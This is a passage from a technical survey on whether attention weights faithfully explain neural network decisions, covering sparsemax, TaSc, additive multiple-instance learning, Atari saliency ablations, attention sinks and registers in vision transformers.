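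Tutek and Šnajder observed this by computing the classifier's prediction from each value vector alone. Their output layer is linear before the final conversion to a probability, so its output before that conversion is the attention-weighted average of the outputs for the separate vectors, as in the three-token classifier. In one example from the ordinary BiLSTM, nearly every word, however neutral, gave almost the same probability as the full sentence. With tying, the average probability per word fell from 0.887 to 0.615 on AG News and from 0.712 to 0.586 on SST, where 0.5 means undecided. These figures explain the insensitivity to shuffling more directly than conicity does, because they measure what the output layer predicts from each vector.

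There is also reason to be cautious about the largest losses. With tying, uniform weights reduced the F1 score on IMDB from 87.1 to 30.9, which is worse than random guessing. If most vectors lie near the boundary between the classes, an unfamiliar set of weights may put nearly all the predictions in the same class. As with the collapse on SNLI under uniform weights, a large loss does not show that the highest-weighted words matter most. Tutek and Šnajder say that their changes are not sufficient to make attention a reliable explanation.

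Additional layers can undo some of the benefit. The ordinary BiLSTM lost 13.4 points from shuffling on IMDB with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three. With tying, the losses were 43.3, 41.1 and 21.3 points. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that polarity violations increase with depth. The experiment was preliminary because the researchers reused settings chosen for one layer. The results were also inconsistent, since the three-layer network with the hidden-word task became far more sensitive to shuffling.

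Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, applied the conicity and tying penalties to a BiLSTM and to DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They measured the agreement between four attribution methods that don't use attention weights as scores. On SST, the average Pearson correlation between methods in the BiLSTM rose from 0.65 to 0.90 with the conicity penalty and to 0.86 with tying. In DistilBERT, on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, it rose from 0.31 to 0.48 with the conicity penalty and to 0.57 with tying. But on IMDB, the conicity penalty lowered agreement in the BiLSTM from 0.72 to 0.64.

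Several explanation methods can agree and still be unfaithful, since they can all be wrong in the same way. But if the penalties make a network easier to explain by any method, their benefit is not specific to attention.

### Adding a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras reduced the influence of context in a way that works with any encoder. Their method, Task-Scaling or TaSc, multiplies each value vector by a second number as well as by its attention weight:

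$$c = \sum_j \alpha_j\, s_j\, v_j$$

The score $s_j$ depends only on the word at position $j$. In the simplest version, the network learns one number for each word in its vocabulary, multiplies the word's embedding by that number and adds up the elements of the result.

They tested TaSc with five encoders, two attention scoring functions and five text-classification datasets. F1 scores were mostly similar with and without it. The table shows the average percentage of input words that had to be removed before the decision changed, using the simplest version of TaSc. A lower percentage is better.

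| Encoder | Attention weight, without TaSc | Attention weight, with TaSc | Weight × gradient, without TaSc | Weight × gradient, with TaSc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words processed separately | 41 | 43 | 17 | 15 |
| Convolutional | 45 | 47 | 27 | 16 |
| LSTM | 56 | 48 | 44 | 20 |
| GRU (another recurrent network) | 57 | 45 | 43 | 16 |
| BERT | 59 | 46 | 52 | 29 |

TaSc helped most where the encoder mixes context, and mainly when the researchers ranked words by attention weight multiplied by its gradient. Rankings by raw weight improved less, and when the researchers removed only the top-ranked word, these rankings did worse with TaSc for every encoder except BERT. With the convolutional encoder, for instance, removing that word changed 9.3% of decisions without TaSc and 6.2% with it.

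This happens because the network now multiplies each value vector by $\alpha_j s_j$, while an ordinary attention map shows only $\alpha_j$. A word with an attention weight of 0.665 and a score of 0.1 has an effective weight of only about 0.067, but the map would still colour it strongly. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_j$ includes $s_j$, so multiplying the attention weight by this gradient restores the missing information. TaSc therefore makes corrected weights more useful but can make uncorrected ones less useful.

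The gains appeared with both scoring functions. When words are ranked by weight times gradient, removing the top word changed 11.8% of decisions with dot-product attention, up from 8.2%, and 14.0% with additive attention, up from 11.7%.

Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that weight times gradient with TaSc beat three other attribution methods in 40 of 50 comparisons. But they applied those other methods to networks without TaSc, so the networks differed as well as the explanations. With TaSc, the other methods usually needed fewer removals to overturn a decision too. So part of the improvement may come from the decisions being easier to overturn, as they were in Serrano and Smith's models without encoders.

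### Supervising the map during training

A network can also learn to produce better maps without any new module. In *CAMAL*, Hundal, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with an extra penalty on maps that highlight the background. They call these maps "attention" but produce them with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that weights a network's internal feature maps by the gradients of the class score. Their results therefore apply to attention weights only by analogy, and some of the classifiers, such as ResNet-18, have no attention weights of the kind discussed here.

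The method requires a segmentation mask that marks which pixels belong to the object. If $H_{\text{in}}$ is the average brightness of the map inside the object and $H_{\text{out}}$ the average outside it, the training loss for each image becomes

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,(H_{\text{out}} - H_{\text{in}})$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. Hundal and colleagues tested six networks on breast ultrasound scans, pets and flowers. Overlap between map and object increased enormously, for example from 10.8% to 67.2% for ResNet-18 on pets. That is what the penalty rewards, and it says little about faithfulness. A network could in principle learn to produce a map of the object while still relying on the background, much as Pruthi and colleagues' models learned to hide their use of pronouns.

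Deletion and insertion tests address this concern. Training the same architectures with the penalty improved both scores, lowering the area under the deletion curve by 13.6% and raising the area under the insertion curve by 6.4%. The paper's headline gain of over 35% is relative to networks supervised with rougher object regions derived from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The smaller figures are the relevant ones for judging whether supervision helps at all.

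Accuracy was higher with Hundal and colleagues' penalty in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and dataset, although the vision transformer's accuracy on the pets dataset fell from 86.6% to 84.0%. Training took up to 73% longer with the penalty, but using the trained network requires no extra computation.

Supervision of this kind may work by changing what the network relies on. If a classifier that had recognised cows by the surrounding grass learned to use the cow instead, a map highlighting the cow would become both plausible and faithful. The method is limited because someone must know in advance which evidence the network should use. Developers cannot learn from a network trained this way that the background was informative after all.

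### What happens to context

The main objection to separating value vectors is that many tasks require context. A classifier that treats "not" and "good" separately may misread "not good", however clear its attention map. In Serrano and Smith's word-level models, removing the encoder lowered accuracy on Amazon reviews to 50.2%, from 56.6% with a recurrent encoder and 54.4% with a convolutional one. Jain and Wallace's word-by-word models were comparable to BiLSTMs at classification but markedly worse at question answering. Vashishth and colleagues found learned attention weights indispensable for question answering, among other tasks.

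Mohankumar and colleagues' methods keep the encoder, so they should lose less accuracy. Their accuracy figures, in per cent, include results for a network that processes words separately.

| Task | No context | Ordinary LSTM | Diversity LSTM | Orthogonal LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 80.1 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 87.9 | 93.7 | 92.9 | 93.0 |
| Hospital records, diabetes | 85.4 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 87.1 |
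| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 75.4 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 76.5 |
| bAbI, one fact needed | 42.0 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| bAbI, two facts needed | 33.2 | 40.1 | 40.2 | 56.1 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 37.4 | 63.1 | 58.2 | 54.3 |

On questions about CNN articles, context raised the ordinary LSTM's score by 25.7 points. The Diversity LSTM kept about four fifths of that gain and the Orthogonal LSTM about two thirds. Losses on other tasks were usually small, and the Orthogonal LSTM did much better than the ordinary one on bAbI questions that need two facts. The objection therefore holds for some tasks but not generally. The Diversity LSTM's adjustable penalty also seems safer than the Orthogonal LSTM's fixed rule, since the Orthogonal LSTM had larger losses on CNN articles and diabetes records.

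On SST, context added only 1.7 points, and both methods lost all of that gain. Someone who wants a readable map for that task could use the word-by-word network instead.

The Diversity LSTM's value vectors must still contain context, despite a conicity of 0.07, because the model answered every one-fact bAbI question correctly while the network without context answered only 42% correctly. To answer where Sandra is, the model needs the vector for "garden" to include information about who went there. Otherwise it could not choose "garden" over another place in the story. A map that highlights "garden" would correctly identify the vector the model used, but it would not show that the answer also depended on the word "Sandra".

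## Does the way weights are scored, normalised and pooled matter?

Engineers can change how an attention module scores positions, normalises the scores and pools the value vectors without changing the encoder. Some of these changes give exact guarantees about the module's own calculation. But if the encoder has already mixed information from different words into each value vector, we can learn little about individual words from a guarantee about the vectors.

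### Additive and dot-product scores

Jain and Wallace ran their experiments with both common scoring functions, the scaled dot product and the additive score. If $h_j$ is the encoder's vector for position $j$, the additive score is

$$s_j = w \cdot \tanh(W_1 h_j + W_2 q)$$

where the network learns $w$, $W_1$ and $W_2$. This score has a fixed range after training, because tanh keeps every component between −1 and 1. A dot product has no such limit, so a network can make its weights as extreme as it likes by lengthening the vectors.

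Jain and Wallace describe their results for additive and dot-product scores as generally comparable, so the weak correlations with gradients are not specific to additive attention. Two experiments from the previous section found differences, but in opposite directions, so neither is a good reason to prefer one function. Shuffling the weights did more damage with dot-product scores in Tutek and Šnajder's ordinary BiLSTM on IMDB, while removing the top-ranked word changed more decisions with additive scores in Chrysostomou and Aletras's unmodified networks.

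### From scores to weights

The normalisation function has a larger effect on what a weight means. Softmax gives every position a weight above zero. Sparsemax instead subtracts the same threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero, choosing $\tau$ so that the weights sum to one. Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, use a family of functions called entmax, which includes both:

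$$\alpha_j = \max(0,\; (\gamma - 1)\, s_j - \tau)^{1/(\gamma - 1)}$$

Sparsemax is the case $\gamma = 2$, and the function approaches softmax as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Sigmoid and SoftPlus transform each score separately and don't constrain the sum of the weights. The table shows the result of each function for the three-token example, whose scores are 2, 1 and 0.

| Function | Weight of position $j$ | Weights | Sum |
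|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $e^{s_j} / \sum_i e^{s_i}$ | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1 |
| Entmax, $\gamma = 1.5$ | $\max(0, s_j/2 - \tau)^2$ | 0.831, 0.169, 0 | 1 |
| Sparsemax | $\max(0, s_j - \tau)$ | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | $1/(1 + e^{-s_j})$ | 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 | 2.11 |
| SoftPlus | $\ln(1 + e^{s_j})$ | 2.127, 1.313, 0.693 | 4.13 |

Sparsemax gives the second token zero weight here because its score is a full point below the first token's. If the second token's score were 1.2 instead of 1, the weights would be 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

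The choice of function also changes the model's answer. If the three tokens have effects of −1, +4 and +1 per unit of weight, the output is 0.40 under softmax, −1 under sparsemax and 3.82 under SoftPlus, so the sparsemax classifier answers "no" where the others answer "yes". In practice, nobody would swap the function after training like this, because a network trained with sparsemax would learn different scores. The sparsemax map would correctly show that the whole output comes from the first token, but like the softmax map, it wouldn't show whether that token counted for or against "yes".

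### Relative and absolute weights

Suppose the three scores were −8, −9 and −10 because nothing in the input matched the query. Softmax, sparsemax and entmax would give the same weights as before, since they depend only on the differences between scores. All three force the weights to sum to one, so an attention map made with them cannot show that nothing in the input mattered. Sigmoid and SoftPlus would give all three tokens weights below 0.0004.

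Softmax weights are also hard to compare between inputs. Adding ten more tokens with a score of 0 to the original example would lower the first token's weight from 0.665 to 0.350, even though its score and value vector would stay the same. A weight of 0.05 is about average in a 19-word sentence but nine times the average in a 179-word review.

Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, calls the missing ability abstention. A head that finds nothing relevant must still put its full weight somewhere, and trained transformers often put it on an attention sink. A remedy that Miller proposed in 2023 adds 1 to the denominator of softmax:

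$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{1 + \sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

With 1 added to the softmax denominator, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.610, 0.225 and 0.083, which sum to 0.917. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give weights that sum to 0.0005, so the head contributes almost nothing. Some models replace the added 1 with a number learned separately for each head.

Absolute weights remove one source of error, but the map still leaves out the value vectors. A small weight on a very long vector can have a large effect, as in the models that Pruthi and colleagues trained to use pronouns while giving them little attention weight. The scale of SoftPlus weights is also ambiguous. They have no upper limit, so a network could double every weight and halve every value vector without changing its output.

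### Does sparser attention find the influential inputs?

Several researchers promoted sparse attention because a map that highlights three words is easier to read than one that shades two hundred. Correia and colleagues trained translation models in which each head learns its own $\gamma$ between 1 and 2. These models scored 0.1 to 0.9 BLEU points higher than softmax models in four language pairs, but trained at three quarters of the speed. Many encoder heads became very sparse while others stayed dense, and the heads differed more from one another than in an ordinary transformer. Correia and colleagues consider this a gain in interpretability because it helps reveal what each head specialises in. This is evidence about how readable the heads are, but a readable map can still be unfaithful.

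In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparse weights identify influential inputs. They trained BiLSTMs with additive attention and small two-layer transformers with dot-product attention on three text-classification datasets. They compared the attention weights with gradients, separately for the words themselves and for the encoder's vectors, and reported the mean Kendall's τ for each comparison.

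| Network and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

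Sparsemax made the BiLSTM's weights an almost perfect guide to which vectors mattered, partly because a vector with zero weight adds nothing to the context vector and so ranks last by both weight and importance. This guarantee is still useful, since softmax provides no equivalent. The improvement did not extend to words, where four of the six correlations fell. Leave-one-out scores for words rose in three cases and fell in three.

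The gap arises because the encoder mixes information from many words into each vector. Meister and colleagues measured how evenly the influence on each vector was spread over the words, from 0 (one word) to 1 (all words equally). With sparsemax, the averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.91, so a few highlighted vectors did not correspond to a few words.

Meister and colleagues go further and suggest that sparsity may make attention less useful as an explanation, because the network responds by spreading information over more vectors. Their results give this little support. The spread was smaller with sparsemax than with softmax in five of six comparisons, though most of the differences were small. They also test a version of sparsemax with an adjustable parameter, where larger values mean sparser weights, and conclude that sparser attention spreads importance more evenly over the words. But the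 correlations they report between this parameter and evenness are negative (−0.41 to −0.94), which implies the opposite, so either the sign or the conclusion is wrong. Meister and colleagues also cite a contrary result by Treviso and Martins, who found sparsity helpful for explaining decisions. This leaves the more modest conclusion that sparse weights do not reliably point to influential words.

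### Removing connections throughout a language model

A newer line of work applies sparsity to every attention layer instead of one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, two language models, with an on–off switch for each pair of positions. A sigmoid of the query–key product sets the probability that the switch is on:

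$$c_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad A_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(\sigma(q_i \cdot k_j))$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the ordinary softmax weight. Draye and colleagues don't rescale the weights that remain, so a head can switch everything off. Training minimised the expected number of open switches while holding the model's prediction loss near its original level. It rose from 3.48 to about 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 in OLMo. Only 0.22% and 0.44% of the connections stayed active. In GPT-2 that is far less than one per query, so most queries in most heads read nothing at all.

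Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts with different correct answers to find the parts of each model responsible for a behaviour. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on the other prompt, ranked the components by the effect, and counted how many they had to keep to preserve 90% of the preference for the right answer. On a letter-copying task, ordinary GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse version needed 9. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

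This evidence is closer to faithfulness than a correlation is, because it comes from intervening on the network. It shows that the sparse models are simpler to explain, but not that their attention weights explain them, since the ranking came from the interventions rather than the weights. Draye and colleagues advise against treating such circuits as complete explanations. The circuits also describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, lists the need for fine-tuning as the method's main limitation.

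The results look better than those of Meister and colleagues partly because of where the sparsity applies. A BiLSTM mixes information between words before attention is applied, so sparse attention weights cannot prevent that mixing. In a transformer, information moves between positions only through attention, so removing most of the connections in every layer leaves much less mixing.

### Sigmoid gates that select evidence

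Pathology provides a more direct test. A digital tissue slide is too large for a network to process at once, so software cuts it into hundreds or thousands of patches. Usually only the whole slide has a label, such as a cancer subtype. Training on labelled groups of unlabelled items, here slides and their patches, is called multiple-instance learning. Most classifiers of this kind pool the patches with attention, and pathologists see the weights as a heatmap.

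In *GCE-MIL*, Li and Su (2026) tested these heatmaps with nine classifier designs on nine datasets. They either kept only the highest-ranked patches or removed them, then measured the average change in the classifier's score.

| Patches | Change when keeping only these | Change when removing these |
|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.180 | +0.001 |
| Highest attention weights | −0.078 | −0.033 |
| Highest gradients | −0.063 | −0.042 |
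| Chosen by Li and Su's selector | +0.004 | −0.176 |

Attention did better than chance, but the classifiers performed nearly as well without the patches it ranked highest, partly because patches can be redundant. In one breast-cancer dataset, Li and Su found that 73% of slides had at least two separate groups of patches that each preserved the prediction. A classifier may therefore have used the removed patches even if removing them had little effect.

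Their selector gives each patch a sigmoid gate between 0 and 1, which multiplies the patch's vector or adjusts its attention score. In the component ablation, most of the improvement came from limiting how many patches the network could use, so the sigmoid is probably not the main reason for the result in the last row of the table. On the breast-cancer dataset, removing the patches chosen by a basic selector reduced performance by 0.090. Adding a penalty for choosing more than about 5% of the patches raised the reduction to 0.318. A better rule for converting gates into a fixed selection raised it to 0.377, and tying the selection to descriptions of tissue features raised it to 0.403.

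Li and Su also trained the classifier and selector together, so the classifier was trained on slides in which most patches had faded. An ordinary classifier is not, so part of its drop in performance in the keep-only test may come from unfamiliar input. Neither this study nor the one on language models compares sigmoid with softmax while keeping everything else the same.

### Classifying each part before adding

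In all these designs the network still pools first and predicts afterwards. If the layers after pooling are non-linear, even a perfectly accurate set of weights cannot reveal what each part contributed. Javed, Juyal and colleagues, in *Additive MIL* (2022), reverse the order. With $f(x_i)$ for the vector of patch $i$ and $\psi$ for the classifying layers, the two designs are

$$\text{ordinary: } \psi\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i f(x_i)\Big), \qquad \text{additive: } \sum_i \psi\big(\alpha_i f(x_i)\big)$$

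The additive version gives every patch a score for each class, and the scores add up exactly to the output. The sign of a score shows whether the patch counts for or against that class. An attention weight shows neither the direction of a patch's effect nor the class it affects. For example, Javed and colleagues note that benign tissue resembling cancer may get a large weight because it is evidence against a cancer diagnosis.

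The three-token classifier is already additive because its output layer is linear. The ordinary and additive designs differ only when $\psi$ is non-linear. Let two patches have weighted values of 0.6 each, and let $\psi(c) = \max(0, c - 1)$, which is zero unless $c$ exceeds 1. The ordinary design outputs $\psi(1.2) = 0.2$, although neither patch would produce anything alone, so there is no natural way to divide the 0.2 between them. The additive design applies $\psi$ to each patch separately and outputs $0 + 0 = 0$. Its explanation is exact because each patch contributes separately, but for the same reason it cannot detect the combination.

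Javed and colleagues acknowledge this loss of flexibility but found no dataset where they thought it mattered. On three cancer datasets, making the standard attention model additive raised accuracy from 77.3% to 83.0%, from 88.3% to 88.6% and from 87.8% to 91.5%. They suggest that the constraint reduces overfitting. The same change lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets for a model that simply averages the patches. They do not report how much accuracy varied between training runs, so the smaller differences may be noise.

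They also took both kinds of heatmap from one additive model and compared them with the tumour regions that a pathologist had outlined. The area under the precision–recall curve was 0.42 for the patch scores and 0.36 for the attention weights. This comparison measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The argument for the patch scores' faithfulness is that they sum exactly to the model's output, which doesn't need an experiment to establish.

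That argument has limits. The weights still come from softmax, so removing one patch changes the weights, and therefore the scores, of all the others. Javed and colleagues prove that patch scores correspond to Shapley values, a standard way of sharing a total among contributors, but this requires the other weights to stay fixed when a patch is absent. They also built an additive version of TransMIL, a transformer that exchanges information between patches before pooling. Its scores also add up exactly, but each one comes from a vector that contains information about other patches. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) argues that even a heatmap of exact scores gives users limited insight, since it only highlights regions.

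Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, compared pooling rules with an input-removal test on 85 datasets of measurements over time, such as heart recordings and electricity use. Their attention weights lie between 0 and 1 and need not sum to one. They tried additive pooling and a variant called conjunctive pooling, which multiplies by the weight after classification:

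$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_i a_i\, \psi(f(x_i))$$

The choice between additive and conjunctive pooling matters at low weights. A part with a weight of zero contributes nothing in conjunctive pooling, but in additive pooling it still contributes $\psi(0)$, which can be nonzero.

The test removes time points in order of importance and measures how much faster the prediction decays than when they are removed in random order. Conjunctive pooling gave the best explanations, scoring 6.00, against 5.71 for a standard attribution method applied to networks that average all time points equally. It was also slightly more accurate (84.6% against 84.1%). Explanations from attention pooling did poorly, which Early and colleagues attribute to attention weights being the same for every class. Those weights were already free of the sum-to-one rule, so dropping it was evidently not enough to make them good explanations.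 The comparison involves different trained networks, so some of the difference in scores may come from how easily each network's predictions change.

### The Atari ablations

In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) varied normalisation, pooling and several other details of a single attention module. They added the module after the convolutional layers of networks that learn to play Atari games from the screen. It computes a SoftPlus weight for each region of the image and multiplies the region's features by that weight. The standard version neither normalises the weights nor adds the regions together, so later layers still receive each region separately. For every variant and game, Nikulin and colleagues trained five agents from different random seeds and evaluated each one 8,192 times. The table gives mean game scores.

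| Version | BeamRider | Breakout | Enduro | MsPacman | Seaquest | SpaceInvaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention module | 6,949 | 618 | 3,808 | 4,874 | 1,920 | 3,867 |
| Standard module | 6,634 | 624 | 5,094 | 5,421 | 2,440 | 9,359 |
| Weights normalised to sum to one | 6,584 | 598 | 4,524 | 3,409 | 1,161 | 11,206 |
| Regions summed (sum-pooling) | 3,356 | 520 | 1,917 | 4,317 | 1,150 | 1,847 |
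| 1×1 kernels instead of 3×3 | 6,870 | 621 | 4,701 | 4,887 | 2,252 | 5,673 |
| No final ReLU before the module | 6,777 | 589 | 4,814 | 5,049 | 2,013 | 2,929 |
| Module after first layer | 7,468 | 640 | 4,942 | 4,720 | 2,181 | 9,395 |
| Module after every layer | 6,588 | 633 | 5,950 | 4,978 | 2,083 | 2,855 |

Sum-pooling has the clearest effect, lowering scores in all six games. Nikulin and colleagues suggest that this is because it discards information about position, such as where the ball and paddle are in Breakout. But it also shrinks the network to about a seventh of its size, so the lower scores could instead be due to lost capacity. Normalisation reduced scores substantially in MsPacman and Seaquest and made little difference in BeamRider and Breakout, while the score in SpaceInvaders was higher with it.

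Removing the ReLU, a function that sets negative values to zero, lowered the score sharply only in SpaceInvaders, by 69%. Scores in four other games fell by 5 to 18%, and one rose slightly. These figures do not match the paper's claim that removing the ReLU "severely degrades performance". The standard module's score in SpaceInvaders is also a poor baseline because its standard deviation (13,230) is larger than its mean, so a few exceptionally good runs could account for the apparent loss. Placing a module after every layer lowered the SpaceInvaders score just as much, yet the paper describes that change as having no impact on performance. In the versions with sum-pooling, removing the ReLU raised scores in some games and lowered them in others.

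None of these scores measures faithfulness, because a component can be essential for playing well without affecting whether the map shows what the agent relied on, and the reverse can also be true. Nikulin and colleagues evaluated some maps by comparing them with recordings of where human players looked. They reported this comparison for only five models and five games, and it covered only one of the changes in the table, sum-pooling. Adding sum-pooling made the maps less like human gaze in four games and more like it in Breakout, as measured by how strongly a map highlights the places where people looked. They assessed the module's position by visual inspection, and judged the maps less coherent after the first layer and very blurry when they combined all the layers.

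Similarity to human gaze is a form of plausibility. Testing faithfulness would instead mean hiding the highlighted regions from a trained agent and checking whether it chose a different action.

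## Do sinks, registers and gates make attention maps more faithful?

In many transformers, attention maps are brightest at a position that carries little information about the input, such as the first token of a text or a patch of plain background. Several methods remove these attention sinks, and the maps usually look better afterwards. Whether the maps are also more faithful depends on what the sinks contributed to the output and where the model does that computation once they are gone.

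### One bright spot, two computations

A sink often forms when a head has no useful update to make, because softmax still requires its attention weights to sum to one. The head can learn to put nearly all of that weight on a position whose value vector is close to zero, much as BERT does with its separator token. The head's output is then also close to zero, so the residual connection carries the representation forward almost unchanged. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs et al., 2026) calls this a no-operation sink and distinguishes it from a broadcast sink, which also collects most of the weight but has a value vector of ordinary length. Every position that attends to a broadcast sink receives almost the same vector, so the head adds shared information to the whole input.

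Adding a fourth token with a score of 6 to the three-token classifier illustrates both. The new token gets a weight of 0.973, and the original three share the remaining 0.027. If the new token has no effect on the output, the output falls from 0.40 to 0.01, so the head contributes almost nothing. If it has an effect of +3 per unit of weight, the output is 2.93, nearly all of it from the new token. The attention map is the same in both cases because the weights depend only on the scores.

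A head can also switch off for some queries and not for others. If another query gave the fourth token a score of −4, the token's weight would be 0.002 and the output would return to 0.40.

Fesser and colleagues use two measurements to tell the sinks apart. One is the length of the sink's value vector relative to the other value vectors in the same head. Suppose every query gives the sink $s$ at least $1-\epsilon$ of its weight and the head's output is never longer than $\delta$. Then

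$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the length of the longest value vector. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $V_{\max} = 1$, the sink's vector cannot be longer than 0.17, because the other positions have too little weight to cancel anything longer. The other measurement is the stable rank of the head's output, which is roughly the number of independent directions in it. A broadcast sink brings this close to 1, since every position receives a multiple of the same vector.

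They checked these signs on small networks trained on tasks with known solutions. In one task, a network had to leave some tokens unchanged and reduce others to zero. Tokens that needed no change gave the sink 99.3% of their attention, and the others gave it 1.2%. The sink's value vector was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one. Setting it to zero left the error at 0.019, but replacing it with an ordinary one raised the error to 0.500. The attention weight was therefore large enough to affect the output, and the head added almost nothing only because the sink's value vector was short.

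In the other task, a two-layer network had to find one token and add a rotated copy of it to every position. Zeroing that token's value vector in the second layer raised the error from 0.05 to 3.07, while zeroing another token's vector made almost no difference.

Fesser and colleagues found both no-operation and broadcast sinks in DINOv2-G, the largest version of a widely used vision transformer. Sinks in its early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a rank near 1. Interventions on pretrained vision transformers supported this interpretation. Zeroing the value vectors of no-operation sinks barely changed the final patch representations, while zeroing those of broadcast sinks changed them substantially.

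A result from Fesser and colleagues complicates the idea that broadcast sinks summarise the image. Replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with a sink vector from a different image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary vector. In the heads they tested, much of the broadcast was apparently the same for every image. A map that highlights such a sink correctly shows where the head's output came from, but the part of the image at that position explains little of the output. Multiplying the attention weights by value norms would dim a no-operation sink on the map but leave a broadcast sink bright.

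### Registers

Timothée Darcet and colleagues proposed registers in 2023, in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*. They had noticed bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. These patches' vectors were unusually long and contained little about the patch itself but much about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the network was storing global information in redundant patches, so they added a few extra tokens, the registers, to the input to hold that information instead. The registers' starting vectors are learned and are the same for every image. Attention runs over patches and registers together, and the network discards the registers after the last layer.

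This requires training a new network. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) added a register to an existing one. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an image model trained on captioned pictures, the long vectors appeared after the feed-forward network of layer 6, and fewer than ten of its neurons were consistently very active at those positions. Jiang and colleagues added one extra token, copied each of these neurons' highest activation to it and set the neurons to zero everywhere else. The long vectors then formed at the extra token instead of in the image. The model's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs whose labels it was not trained on, stayed at 71.3%. When they set the neurons to zero without adding the token, accuracy dropped by about 20%, so the network needs these outliers even though they spoil its attention maps.

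Jiang and colleagues also used the neurons to move outliers onto chosen patches, and found that an outlier retains little of the image beneath it. Misleading words written on an object can cause CLIP, a related model, to misclassify it. Such attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time, but only 7.5% of the time when the researchers moved outliers onto the words, about the same as when they blanked out the words in the image (7.6%). A model therefore probably did not rely on what a patch depicts when that patch is a bright outlier.

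Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) tested the original account on more architectures in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*. They defined outliers as the 2% of tokens with the longest vectors in each model, then trained simple classifiers on single tokens to identify either the object in the image or the token's position. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy in percent.

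| Model | Object, ordinary token | Object, outlier | Position, ordinary token | Position, outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 50.0 | 68.3 | 45.5 | 7.6 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 59.2 | 69.5 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| DeiT3-M | 69.2 | 79.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Swin-S | 74.1 | 76.2 | 19.4 | 13.4 |
| PVT-b2 | 69.3 | 63.5 | 37.8 | 100.0 |

In the first three models, outliers contain more information about the whole image than ordinary tokens do. The loss of position information is large only in DINOv2-G. In PVT-b2, which reduces the image's resolution in stages, outliers are worse than ordinary tokens for recognising objects, but their position can be recovered perfectly. Outliers also appeared in some small models, although Darcet and colleagues had associated them with large ones.

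Baxevanakis and colleagues point out that a bright spot on an attention map is not the same as an unusually long vector. The two nearly coincide in DINOv2-G, but DINOv2-L has a dominant attention spot where the vector is not exceptionally long. The two can also occur separately in language models. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) changed how a model normalises its vectors, which reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but sinks remained almost as common. A method that removes long vectors may therefore leave sinks behind.

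The reassessment did support registers themselves. They removed the visible bright spots from DINOv2-G's maps, and the model's ImageNet accuracy rose slightly, from 86.90% to 87.29%. Baxevanakis and colleagues could test registers only on the DINOv2 family, because no other pretrained models with registers were available.

However, Fesser and colleagues found that sinks persisted in DINOv2-G with registers, where the registers absorbed most of the attention that sinks would otherwise have received. Most of the new sinks had short value vectors, and a smaller group broadcast shared information. The network still performed both computations, but in the registers, which a map of the image does not show.

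### What the clean maps leave out

People who read a vision transformer's attention map usually assume that the network describes an image by averaging its patches. In this view, the weights come from the class token, an extra token whose final vector represents the whole image. Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, call this the patch integration assumption. They tested it on four DINOv2 models with registers, from 21 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Leaving the residual connection aside, they write the class token's output in the final attention layer as

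$$o = \sum_{i \in \text{patches}} \alpha_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{registers}} \alpha_j v_j$$

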